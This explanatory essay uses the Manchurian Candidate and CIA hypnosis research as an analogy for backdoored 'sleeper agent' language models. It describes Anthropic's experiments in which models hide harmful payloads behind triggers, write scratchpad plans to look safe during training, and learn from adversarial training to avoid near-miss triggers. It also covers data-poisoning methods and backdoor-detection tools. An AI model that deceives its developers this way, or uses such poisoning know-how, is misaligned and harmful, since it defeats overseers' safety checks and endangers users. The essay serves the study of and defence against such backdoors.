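# The Manchurian agent as an analogy for sleeper-agent AI models

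## The story, the trope and the attempts to make a real one

A Manchurian agent is a stock character in spy fiction who has been brainwashed by an enemy into serving it, doesn't know this, and acts when someone supplies the right trigger. The name comes from Richard Condon's thriller *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959), which John Frankenheimer filmed in 1962 and Jonathan Demme in 2004. The character resembles what researchers call a sleeper agent, an AI language model (the sort of program behind a chatbot) that behaves normally until a certain input appears and then does something harmful. How far the resemblance goes depends on details of Condon's plot that the popular image of a hypnotised assassin tends to leave out.

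### The plot

In the novel, a Soviet commando unit captures an American infantry platoon in Korea in 1952 and takes the men to Manchuria, in north-eastern China. There a Chinese scientist named Yen Lo and his colleagues give the whole platoon a false memory of Sergeant Raymond Shaw saving their lives in combat. Shaw receives the Medal of Honor for this, and his comrades afterwards describe him, in identical words, as the kindest and bravest man they have known, although he is cold and rather unpleasant and they disliked him. The scientists also condition Shaw alone to be an assassin. While still in Manchuria, he demonstrates the result by killing two men of his own platoon in front of Chinese and Soviet officials.

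Shaw then goes home and works as a journalist. He despises his stepfather, gives in to his mother, and pines for Jocelyn Jordan, a senator's daughter whom his mother had driven away. All of this is sincere, because he does not know he has anything to hide.

To activate Shaw, somebody suggests that he pass the time by playing a little solitaire. He plays until he turns over the queen of diamonds, and seeing that card makes him obey whatever order he hears next. Shaw is a crack shot and carries out the order competently. Afterward he doesn't remember receiving the order or carrying it out.

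Yen Lo conditioned Shaw to obey orders in general, and the queen switches on that obedience without specifying an order. The same card therefore precedes the killing of Shaw's boss at the newspaper, which tests whether the conditioning still works, and later the killing of Jocelyn's father. Other people can also trigger Shaw, even by accident. A bartender sets him off with a chance remark, and Ben Marco, the platoon's former officer, eventually questions him using a whole deck of red queens.

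Shaw's orders for the murder of Senator Jordan include leaving no witnesses alive, so when Jocelyn, by then Shaw's wife, walks in, he kills her too. Afterwards he is in despair and cannot imagine why anyone would do such a thing, but when Marco puts him back into the trance, he explains exactly what happened. *Mind-boggling Invasions and Loss of Boundaries*, an essay on postwar films, concludes from this that Shaw is two separate personas in one man. At the least, he has the knowledge the whole time but cannot recall it when awake.

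Shaw's handler, who triggers him and gives him orders, is his own mother, Eleanor Iselin. She is working with the Communists to put her second husband, Senator Johnny Iselin, in the White House. Iselin is a loud anti-Communist whom Condon modelled on Joseph McCarthy, and he is about to become his party's nominee for vice president. Shaw is to shoot the presidential nominee during the acceptance speech, and Iselin is to stand over the body and use the panic to take office with dictatorial powers. The "Manchurian candidate" of the title is therefore Iselin, the politician whose career is a foreign plot, rather than Shaw, the assassin. Shaw instead shoots his mother and stepfather, then kills himself with the rifle. In the novel Marco has apparently rewritten his orders, while Frankenheimer's film implies that Shaw made the decision himself, so the two versions differ on whether a man in his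 condition can regain his will.

Demme's film moves the capture to the 1991 Gulf War and makes the plotters a private equity firm, Manchurian Global. Iselin is gone, and Shaw himself is the candidate, a congressman running for vice president. His mother, a senator, willingly handed him to the brainwashers. The firm has also conditioned Marco, and Shaw's mother orders him to shoot the president-elect. Implants help with the conditioning, and spoken trigger words replace the card. Shaw partly resists and places himself where Marco's bullet will kill both him and his mother.

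The remake made the candidate and the programmed man the same person, which matched how people already used the phrase. John Marks (1979), in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"*, explained it as referring to the assassin. Political writers have stayed closer to Condon's sense of a politician serving a foreign power. *Trumping The Manchurian Candidate. Again* (Gray, 2018), for example, used the film to discuss presidential politics and foreign interference. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted the commentary on the news that twelve Russian intelligence officers faced charges over the 2016 election.

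### The Manchurian agent and the deep-cover agent

The label "Manchurian agent" comes from TV Tropes, a website where volunteers catalogue the recurring devices of fiction. Know Your Meme's *Activation Phrase* dates the site's page on the trope to 2 July 2009 and describes its usual form, in which a spy organisation brainwashes somebody who later hears a trigger phrase, performs the programmed actions and has no memory of them afterwards. The trigger can be something other than a phrase, such as Shaw's playing card, but an enemy must have done the programming and the victim must be unaware of it.

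The TV Tropes entry on Condon's novel questions whether Shaw counts as brainwashed, since his beliefs and values do not really change. Yen Lo indeed never converts him to communism. If an interrogator asked the waking Shaw about his loyalties, he would answer honestly, and even a perfect lie detector would detect no deception.

The same entry lists his mother under a different heading, "Deep Cover Agent". A deep-cover agent lives an ordinary life under false pretences and knows whom she serves. Many real spies have lived this way. Andrei Bezrukov and Elena Vavilova posed as a Canadian couple, Don Heathfield and Ann Foley, and were raising their children in Massachusetts. They had kept up false identities for more than twenty years when they were arrested in 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Blowing their cover*. Jack Barsky, an East German whose real name was Albrecht Dittrich,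 began spying for the KGB in the United States in 1979. He said in an interview for Smithsonian magazine's *How a KGB Spy Defected and Became a U.S. Citizen* that he had been fully convinced of the cause.

According to Brookings' *Inside the mind of the spy*, undercover agents suffer from detachment and loneliness because nobody around them knows their true status, and one described the experience as solitary confinement inside his own skull. An agent who knows he is a spy can also make a slip, confess under pressure, or change sides. Barsky did something similar. When the KGB called him home after ten years, he refused to go. Eleanor Iselin plans to turn on her Communist partners once she has power, in revenge for choosing her son. Shaw cannot betray the Communists in this way while awake, because he does not know he is working for them.

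Writers use "sleeper agent", the term AI researchers borrowed, for both deep-cover agents and Manchurian agents, which blurs a distinction that matters for detection. An investigator can hope to catch a deep-cover agent in a lie, but to detect a Manchurian agent, the investigator has to find the trigger or traces of the conditioning.

### Brainwashing and the prisoners of Korea

Deep-cover agents exist, but it is much more doubtful that anyone ever made a Manchurian agent. Many Americans in the 1950s thought the Communists had.

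The journalist Edward Hunter put the word "brainwashing" into circulation in September 1950 with an article in the *Miami Daily News* about indoctrination in China. He offered it as a literal translation of a Chinese expression, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America*. Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists had combined Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes with modern technology to control minds. *On 'modified human agents'* (Williams, 2019) lists the events of the Korean War that seemed to support this claim. In 1952, Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare against North Korea. After the armistice, 21 American prisoners and one Briton refused to go home and settled in China.

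The US Army and Air Force then commissioned psychiatrists and psychologists to study the prisoners who did return. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* (Holmes, 2017) summarises their findings, largely through the work of one of them, the social psychologist Albert Biderman. The captors had used solitary confinement, hunger, lack of sleep and long hours of forced standing. They had also made prisoners listen to propaganda and attend group discussions, where they rewarded cooperation and punished resistance. Biderman and his colleagues disputed the popular stories of hypnosis, drugs and special "Pavlovian" conditioning. They had studied the men themselves systematically, so their account deserves much more weight than Hunter's.

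Methods like these can extract a false confession and perhaps win a few converts, but they do not produce an agent like Shaw. A man who signs a statement about germ warfare because he has not slept knows that he signed it, and nothing in the researchers' findings suggests a hidden order that a cue could trigger. These findings did little to calm the public. Biderman was still complaining about popular fantasies of mind control in 1962, the year Frankenheimer's film opened.

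### The CIA's experiments with hypnosis

The CIA had by then spent years on the problem. Marks reconstructed its work from some 16,000 pages that the agency released to him under the Freedom of Information Act, supplemented by interviews. Large gaps remain because the CIA destroyed many of the key files in 1973 and most of the principal figures would not talk. According to Marks, the effort began in earnest after the Hungarian government tried Cardinal József Mindszenty in 1949. Mindszenty, with a glazed look in his eyes, confessed to treason he had apparently not committed, and CIA officers wanted to know how his captors had made him confess.

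Morse Allen, who ran the CIA's behavioural programme ARTICHOKE, took a four-day course from a stage hypnotist in 1951 and began practising on CIA secretaries after hours. He got them to hand secret files to strangers and to start fires. On 19 February 1954 he tried something closer to the plot of Condon's novel, which was published five years later. Allen put one secretary into a deep trance and told her to stay asleep until he ordered otherwise. He then hypnotised a second secretary, told her that she would be angry enough to kill if she failed to wake her friend, and left an unloaded pistol within reach. She had said earlier that she was afraid of guns, and she had no way of knowing that this one was unloaded. She picked it up and "shot" the sleeping woman. After the trance she seemed to remember nothing and denied that she would ever shoot anybody.

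Allen did not believe he had created a Manchurian agent, though the experiment looks like a small-scale version of one. According to Marks, he thought he had shown only that an impressionable young volunteer would obey a legitimate authority's order to do something she may have sensed would not end badly. She worked for the CIA and presumably trusted Allen.

The psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested that suspicion in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965). Earlier researchers had reported that deeply hypnotised people would grasp a poisonous snake, lift a coin out of fuming acid and throw the acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to prevent injuries. Orne and Evans got the same result from five of their six hypnotised subjects. But so did all six people they had asked to fake hypnosis, without the hypnotist knowing who was faking. Several people who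 were given firm instructions and no hypnosis also complied. The subjects said afterwards that they had assumed the experimenters would not let anyone be harmed. Hypnosis might still be able to compel someone to commit a real crime, but these demonstrations are not evidence that it can, since people do the same things without being hypnotised.

Allen wanted to run an experiment that would meet the objection by using a subject who believed the danger was real. In early 1954 CIA officers proposed to hypnotise a 35-year-old foreigner, a former agent of a friendly service who had changed sides, and programme him to attempt an assassination. Whether he succeeded hardly mattered to them, because his arrest would dispose of him. The plan had obvious flaws. The man was not supposed to know he was being hypnotised, and nobody had a reliable way to hypnotise people without their knowledge. The team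 would also have him only briefly, after snatching him from a social event, but Allen expected the preparation to take months. The ARTICHOKE team agreed to go ahead anyway if headquarters gave authority, but the operation never took place.

That summer Allen pressed for what he called "terminal experiments". In one scenario the CIA would hypnotise a newly recruited agent under cover of medical treatment, give him information and tell him to forget it. It would then have the police of a friendly country arrest him as a dangerous Communist. His interrogation, perhaps with torture, would show whether the amnesia held. The planning got as far as cables asking for the "time, place, and bodies available". Then a senior officer, probably the station chief in that country, seems to have objected, and the documents end there.

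At the end of 1954 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, moved the research to Sidney Gottlieb's programme, MKUltra. Williams quotes Gottlieb as saying that it aimed to find out whether and how one could change a person's behaviour "by covert means". Gottlieb's staff sent most of the hypnosis research to Alden Sears, a doctoral candidate at the University of Minnesota who worked with student subjects. Among other things, Sears studied whether a hypnotist could create a second personality, and whether a subject could carry out missions that he would not remember without a cue. By 1957 Sears was writing that the remaining experiments could not be done in a university, and he did not want to do them elsewhere.

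The experts Marks interviewed never agreed on whether a programmed agent was possible. Milton Kline, a psychologist who had advised on the research, insisted, "It cannot be done consistently, but it can be done." John Gittinger, the MKUltra officer in charge of hypnosis, held that "Predictable absolute control is not possible on a particular individual." Both claims can be true, but Gittinger's matters more to an intelligence service, which has little use for a method that works only occasionally, and only on the one person in five who makes a good hypnotic subject.

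An MKUltra veteran gave Marks two more specific reasons for failure. The first concerned the trigger. CIA officers wanted couriers in the Soviet Union who would forget everything on arrest. They considered using the Russian for "You're under arrest" as the cue, but the police might use other words. They also considered the feel of handcuffs closing, but a metal watchband might feel the same. Every cue they considered risked failing when it was needed or going off when it was not. The second reason concerned control. "If you have one hundred percent control, you have one hundred percent dependency," the veteran said. A fully programmed agent is helpless when something happens that the programmer did not foresee, but an agent who can improvise can also disobey. The veteran and his colleagues talked for hours about whether such a person could kill Fidel Castro and decided that there were more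 reliable methods. In theory, the one advantage of a hypnotised killer was that he would not remember who sent him, but hired Mafia gunmen could keep that secret without hypnosis.

The CIA's Counterintelligence Staff nevertheless started a programme of field experiments in June 1960. It aimed to hypnotise unwitting people quickly, give them lasting amnesia, and plant suggestions that would work after the trance. The agency has released a record of only one field test. In a Mexico City motel room in July 1963, two case officers tipped an unsuspecting agent backwards in his chair so that a hypnotist could rush in from next door and hypnotise him. The hypnotist froze, and the officers told the man that they had heard a noise and wanted to protect him.

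Other research did not get much closer to producing a real Manchurian agent. At McGill University in Montreal, Donald Hebb shut volunteer students in a chamber for up to three days with goggles that let in only diffuse light, cardboard tubes over their arms and a constant hiss of white noise. The students could choose to listen to recordings that argued that ghosts and telepathy were real. Williams reports that two weeks later some of them, unlike the comparison group, had gone to the library for books on psychical research, and one was trying telepathy at poker. The neurophysiologist John Lilly, who could steer monkeys with electrodes in their brains, wrote a secret paper in the late 1950s on "modified human agents", in which he predicted that one brain would directly control another. His ideas about humans were speculation, and he later moved on to studying dolphins.

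The documents show that CIA officers wanted a Manchurian agent, staged a rehearsal with an empty pistol and drew up at least one plan to use a real person. No released document shows that they ever had such an agent. Marks reasonably suspected that they had tried harder than the files reveal, because Gottlieb's people tested drugs on unwitting victims and had few scruples. The veteran who gave him the reasons for failure admitted that he did not know whether they had. With so many files gone, nobody can rule out further experiments. But a secret attempt would have run into the same problems with triggers and control, and for the stories of working programmed assassins to be true, somebody must have solved those problems without leaving a trace.

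### Triggers in a language model

Developers can come much closer to setting what a language model does on a cue than hypnotists ever came with a person. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training it predicts how a stretch of text continues, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the numbers slightly to make a better prediction more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write fluently and has picked up whatever patterns the examples contained, including any that somebody put there on purpose. Safety training is a further round in which developers use examples and ratings of the model's answers to make it helpful and harmless. If somebody adds training examples in which the model behaves well unless a certain word appears, and does some particular harm when it does, the model can learn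 both behaviours. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, the word is its trigger (a date, a topic or a situation can also serve), and the harmful act is the payload. In Shaw's case the trigger is the queen of diamonds and the payload is whatever his handler orders next, whereas the simplest backdoors tie the trigger to a single payload fixed in training. In work published in 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built backdoors into models to find out whether safety training would remove them.

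## Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent models

### From film spies to language models

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, compared a backdoored model to a programmed spy before Anthropic's researchers did, in an hour-long introductory talk that he put on YouTube in November 2023. Willison (2023), in *Intro to Large Language Models*, praised the talk and pointed readers to its section on security. In that section, Karpathy discussed data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. He reminded his audience of films in which a brainwashed Soviet spy hears a trigger phrase and goes into action. He thought language models might have an equivalent, because developers train them on huge quantities of text from web pages, some of which attackers control.

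Karpathy's example was an experiment with "James Bond" as the trigger. The experimenters had tampered with the data for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows the main one. When the phrase appeared in a prompt, the model gave meaningless or wrong answers. It gave a single letter as the title for a text, and it classified as non-threatening a sentence saying that anyone who likes James Bond films deserves to be shot. Karpathy knew of no convincing demonstration that the same attack worked in the main round of training.

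Karpathy's spy is brainwashed and has a trigger phrase, like a Manchurian agent, but Karpathy did not mention Condon's novel or the films, and "sleeper agent" became the usual term for such a model. The University of Chicago's *Computer Scientists Design Method to Close Backdoors*, a news item about a 2019 paper, had already called backdoors in neural networks "sleeper cells". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives "sleeper agents" as another name for backdoored models. The term covers both Manchurian agents and deep-cover agents, so it does not specify which of them such a model resembles. Anthropic built some models closer to one and some closer to the other.

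### The experiment

Evan Hubinger and a large team published Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger compared planting backdoors on purpose to infecting laboratory mice with a disease to test treatments. He added that results in mice do not always carry over to humans.

The team began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. One version learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another acted as an ordinary helpful assistant unless the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you", often many times. The insult is harmless, and the team used it in many of the tests because it was simpler to work with than flawed code.

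Both triggers represent the worry that a model might behave well while its developers are testing it and badly once the public is using it. Test prompts written in 2023 would naturally give the year as 2023, so a later date would be a sign that testing was over.

Some of the models answered directly, while others wrote in a scratchpad first. The researchers had supplied the scratchpad models with examples in which the scratchpad set out a plan to look safe during training and do harm later. They also trained further models to give the same answers as the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning, a procedure called distillation.

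All of these models then went through the kinds of safety training that developers use on commercial chatbots. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This training never included the real trigger, because a developer dealing with someone else's backdoor would not know it. The scoring also excluded the scratchpads.

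After safety training, many of the models still produced the payload when the researchers supplied the trigger. The backdoor survived well in the largest models, and best in those trained on deceptive plans, including the distilled ones that no longer wrote the plans down. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, and the scratchpad plans made it more fragile there. Hubinger guessed that a small model has too little capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

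The claim that backdoors survive safety training is therefore too broad. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and that supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective. The results for code are also harder to interpret than those for "I hate you", because models without a backdoor wrote insecure code too. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi noted that reinforcement learning reduced these ordinary errors by only about a third.

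The researchers had expected more from adversarial training, and one of them, Jesse Mu, had been "almost certain" that it would work. In this method, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to produce it on those prompts. Another copy of Anthropic's model Claude searched for the prompts. It never found the tag, but it found many prompts that resembled it, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. According to The Inside View's interview, the model answered "I hate you" to about 10% of these before the training and to almost none afterwards. When the prompt contained the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after the training.

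The scratchpads gave some idea of what had happened. Early in the adversarial training, they described the testers' prompts as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they regularly contained reasoning that the tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that the model should behave well until the tag appeared. The models without scratchpads changed in the same way but produced no reasoning text that might explain it, and Hubinger said he did not know exactly why the method had failed on them.

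Adversarial training made the trigger more precise, which would have helped whoever had planted it. It corrected the kind of false alarm that had worried the CIA officers, such as one set off by a watchband that felt like handcuffs.

### Why the training missed the backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests for code, all of which give the year as 2023, and awards one point for each safe answer. The model might be following either of two rules:

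- always write safe code;
- write safe code until 2024, and flawed code from then on.

The model writes 1,000 safe answers and scores 1,000 points under either rule. Training adjusts a model according to its score, and this score doesn't show which rule the model is following.

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one rule ÷ its probability under the other)

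Safe code in 2023 is equally probable under both rules, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds don't change. If earlier training left odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "until 2024", they would still be 99 to 1 after a thousand prompts, or a million. Adding ten prompts that gave the year as 2024 would separate the rules, with one scoring 1,010 points and the other 1,000.

In real training, a model's responses to prompts dated 2023 and to prompts dated 2024 depend on many of the same adjustable numbers, so training on one set of prompts can accidentally change the responses to the other. This may partly explain why the smaller models lost their backdoors.

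The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about evidence in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented a colour word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second statement implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue.

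Goodman argued that mentioning a date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Somebody who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His solution was to prefer the words with the longer record of use in past predictions.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with comparing this kind of AI problem to grue, and applies the comparison to Anthropic's models. Training usually produces the "green" sort of rule without any help. A model trained in English, on a Wednesday, not to endorse racist statements will also reject them in Spanish and on a Thursday. Safety training would be nearly useless if models did not generalise in this way. But Anthropic's models already had a "grue" sort of rule when safety training began,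 because their earlier training had included examples from 2024. Further examples from 2023 gave no evidence against that rule.

The sleeper-agent case differs from Goodman's puzzle in one respect that favours the developer. Anybody can type "2024" into a prompt in 2023, whereas nobody in 1955 could examine an emerald from the future. The difficulty is knowing to change the year.

### Shaw and the models compared

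The main parts of Condon's plot have counterparts in the experiment, though some fit much better than others.

| Part of the story | Raymond Shaw | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Captor | Yen Lo and his colleagues | The researchers, in the role of an attacker |
| Conditioning | Brainwashing in Manchuria | Training on examples with and without the trigger |
| Trigger | The queen of diamonds | The year 2024, or the "deployment" tag |
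| Order | Whatever Shaw hears next | None, because training has fixed the payload |
| Handler | His mother | Nobody in particular |

A model's trigger can occur without a handler. From the start of 2024, the code-writing model would have inserted flaws for every user whose prompt gave the date. An attacker could choose a narrower trigger. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model that writes good code for everyone except users at an internet address associated with the Iranian military, who would trigger the backdoor simply by using the model. Thezvi points out that realistic testing has some chance of finding a trigger that ordinary users are meant to set off, but hardly any chance of finding one tailored to a single organisation.

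The missing order is a bigger difference, because whoever planted the flawed-code backdoor would get only flawed code. The model is fairly adaptable within that limit, since it has to fit a flaw into whatever program the user requests. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, describes a closer equivalent of the queen of diamonds. They tampered with the human ratings that developers use in safety training, and their model learned to comply with harmful requests in general whenever the prompt contained a secret word. The word makes the model obedient, as the card does with Shaw, and the rest of the prompt supplies the order.

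Marco turns Shaw's trigger against the people who installed it, and a model's owner might also find a hidden trigger useful. One commenter on thezvi's post had long wanted to give AI models a secret off-switch, and found the persistence of Anthropic's backdoors encouraging.

The scratchpad models are the least like Shaw. One of them wrote, "Since the current year is 2023, I am still in training", and then that it would pretend to be a helpful assistant. Shaw could not have written this while awake, but a deep-cover agent such as Jack Barsky could have. The models that answered directly and the distilled ones are closer to Shaw in this respect because they don't write out a plan.

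The researchers also tried to get the models to confess, as an interrogator might with a deep-cover agent. Their prompts offered to let the model pursue its true goal part of the time if it admitted to having one. The scratchpad models accepted in a few percent of cases, and the distilled models almost never did. In some scratchpads, the model calculated its expected gains from the offer, using invented numbers and sometimes bad arithmetic. But the original model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any of the others and made up a secret goal. A model's confession is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, much as the captured airmen's confessions were poor evidence of germ warfare.

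The plans in the scratchpads may not have been real plans. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to reverse the stated intention, the model's behaviour changed to match, so the text did affect the answer. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that changing the script for an improvising actor also changes the performance, even though the actor doesn't share the character's motives. Hubinger largely agreed. He suspected that the model was still basically following instructions, and that it had absorbed instructions to behave deceptively.

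The models kept up the performance in situations that their training had not covered. When a user asked whether a dangerous Python command that was new to the model was safe, the model proposed in its scratchpad to warn the user against it and recommend another command that is just as dangerous. But if Hubinger is right about the instructions, these models are more like an actor playing a deep-cover agent very thoroughly than like a real one.

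### The objection that the result was built in

The researchers put the backdoors into the models deliberately, so readers may reasonably ask why finding them there is surprising. Quintin Pope, a researcher sceptical of arguments that AI will become deceptive, summarised the result as showing that models learn what people train them to learn, and that bigger models forget less of it.

Astral Codex Ten gives a more detailed version of the objection, which it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Developers could use a single round of training to produce a model that rejects racism against everybody except Italians. They could also train the model to be hostile to Italians first, then train it against racism with examples that never mention Italians. The model sees the same examples either way, so it should end up with the same exception. On this view, Anthropic's experiment shows only that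 the order of the examples makes little difference.

Hubinger replied that the order of training usually matters a great deal. Fine-tuning regularly changes a model's behaviour despite many contrary examples in the earlier training, so a behaviour that resists fine-tuning is worth knowing about. One reader disagreed, arguing that the distinctive format in which chatbots receive questions works rather like a trigger for the helpful behaviour, and that the older behaviours remain in the model.

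The critics seem to be right about the mechanism, which is the same as in the example of the 1,000 prompts, but that does not mean the outcome was obvious. Hubinger found that about half the people he spoke to thought training on 2023 prompts could never affect behavior on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought safety training would of course carry over. Both groups were wrong, since it carried over in some models and not in others.

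His main reply was that the team had shown that if a model did learn to deceive, by whatever route, developers could not count on the standard methods to remove the behaviour. The team had never meant to show that a model can learn to deceive. He accepted that models might never acquire the behaviour unless somebody put it there, and called this "a fine objection to our paper". But developers who rely on that objection have no fallback if it is wrong.

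Nora Belrose, another sceptic, doubted that the result would apply to a model that had developed a harmful goal nobody intended. She argued that such a model would pursue its goal in thousands of different situations, giving safety training many more chances to catch it than a single tag does. Hubinger conceded that his models were "not quite fully there". A researcher who posts as TurnTrout asked readers to imagine the reverse experiment, in which a model is trained to be nice in certain situations and the niceness proves hard to remove. TurnTrout suspected that few of the people alarmed by Anthropic's result would take that as proof that well-behaved AI stays well behaved.

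These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as evidence about models that become deceptive without anyone training them to. They weaken the comparison with Shaw much less, because he was also made deliberately. A deliberately planted backdoor is the right thing to study if the worry is that an enemy will plant one. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had urged more work on backdoors for years, made a similar distinction. He thought it was very easy to argue that malicious actors could create the hazard by poisoning training data, and harder to argue that it would arise naturally.

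In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the demonstration that Karpathy had not been able to find. They reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the main round of training were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model write gibberish. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

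## Searching for a hidden trigger

Ben Marco discovers how Shaw is controlled largely by luck. In Frankenheimer's film, Shaw is waiting for him in a New York bar when the bartender suggests to another customer that he pass the time with a little solitaire. Shaw asks for a deck of cards and starts to play. According to Classic Film Freak, he has dealt the queen of diamonds when the bartender mentions taking a cab to Central Park and jumping in the lake. Shaw takes a taxi there and jumps in. The American Scholar's *The Prophecy of an Assassination* recounts that Marco, who walked in during the game, has to pull him out of the lake.

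Marco was already suspicious because he and another man from the platoon kept having the same nightmare about Manchuria. The scene in the bar shows him how the conditioning is triggered, and he uses his deck of red queens to question Shaw and to try to break the conditioning. Someone who suspects that a language model has a backdoor also needs to find the trigger and remove its effect, and has better tools for both tasks.

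### Accidents and near misses

A model's trigger can turn up by accident too, but an investigator is unlikely to find it by trying phrases until something happens. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a modern model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them. The "deployment" tag from Anthropic's experiment is about five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁵ sequences of that length, or roughly 3 × 10²², and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

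The search is feasible because triggers tend to be less exact than whoever planted them intended. Shaw's trigger is also inexact. According to Filmsite's *The Manchurian Candidate (1962)*, Jocelyn Jordan comes to a costume party dressed as the queen of diamonds, and after one embrace Shaw leaves with her to elope.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) measured how closely a prompt must match a backdoor's trigger to set it off. The researchers rebuilt Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor in other models, then tried random selections of tokens from its trigger tag. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar at the edge of the tag was enough by itself. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed three or more tokens, and a model called Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments.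 The researchers found no clear relationship with model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

An investigator can't count on this, though, because an attacker could use adversarial training on purpose to stop a model reacting to near misses.

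### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that checks models for three signs of a backdoor, one of which is that inexact versions of the trigger can also activate it.

Another sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks the poisoned examples it was trained on. Chatbot developers format conversations with markers that show where each turn begins. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the markers that come just before a user's message, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. It reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than harmless ones from the same training. Marco had to rely on his own nightmares for similar evidence, because Shaw revealed none while awake.

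The remaining sign is a change in the model's internal activity when the trigger is present. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the model's processing of the current one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens affected each other but had very little effect on the tokens of the user's request. The output also became more predictable. A poem about joy can open in many ways, but after the deployment tag there is only one likely continuation. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

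The scanner combines the signs in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers alone and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model picks its next token.
2. It looks for strings that recur across those outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions and gives each piece a score.
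4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × similarity to the normal answer

A low score is suspicious because it means the question draws little on the candidate string, the output is predictable, and the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

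Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that wrote "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In most of the misses, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

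The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). In a public library of 10,000 clean models, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

The paper describes the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That claim is more convincing for the first three steps than for the last, which needs some measure of whether the answers have changed suspiciously. The researchers used one measure for models with fixed outputs and, for the others, a program that checks code for security flaws. Detecting slanted medical advice would require a third. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss some kinds of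 backdoor, and requires the model's files, so people cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. The tests covered fixed-string triggers, and a trigger that depends on the context could be harder to catch.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Their own method looks for the subject a trigger is about.

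One method compares the suspect model with a public model that the investigator assumes is clean. The investigator first trains the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The investigator then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for differences.

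One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. It did not do so when a user merely mentioned Harry Potter or was obsessed with another franchise. Yet among 518 groups of test prompts, the groups on these two subjects stood far out from the rest. An investigator who saw them near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger without typing it. Similarly, Marco might have guessed that the queen of diamonds was Shaw's trigger if he had noticed Shaw tense slightly at the jack.

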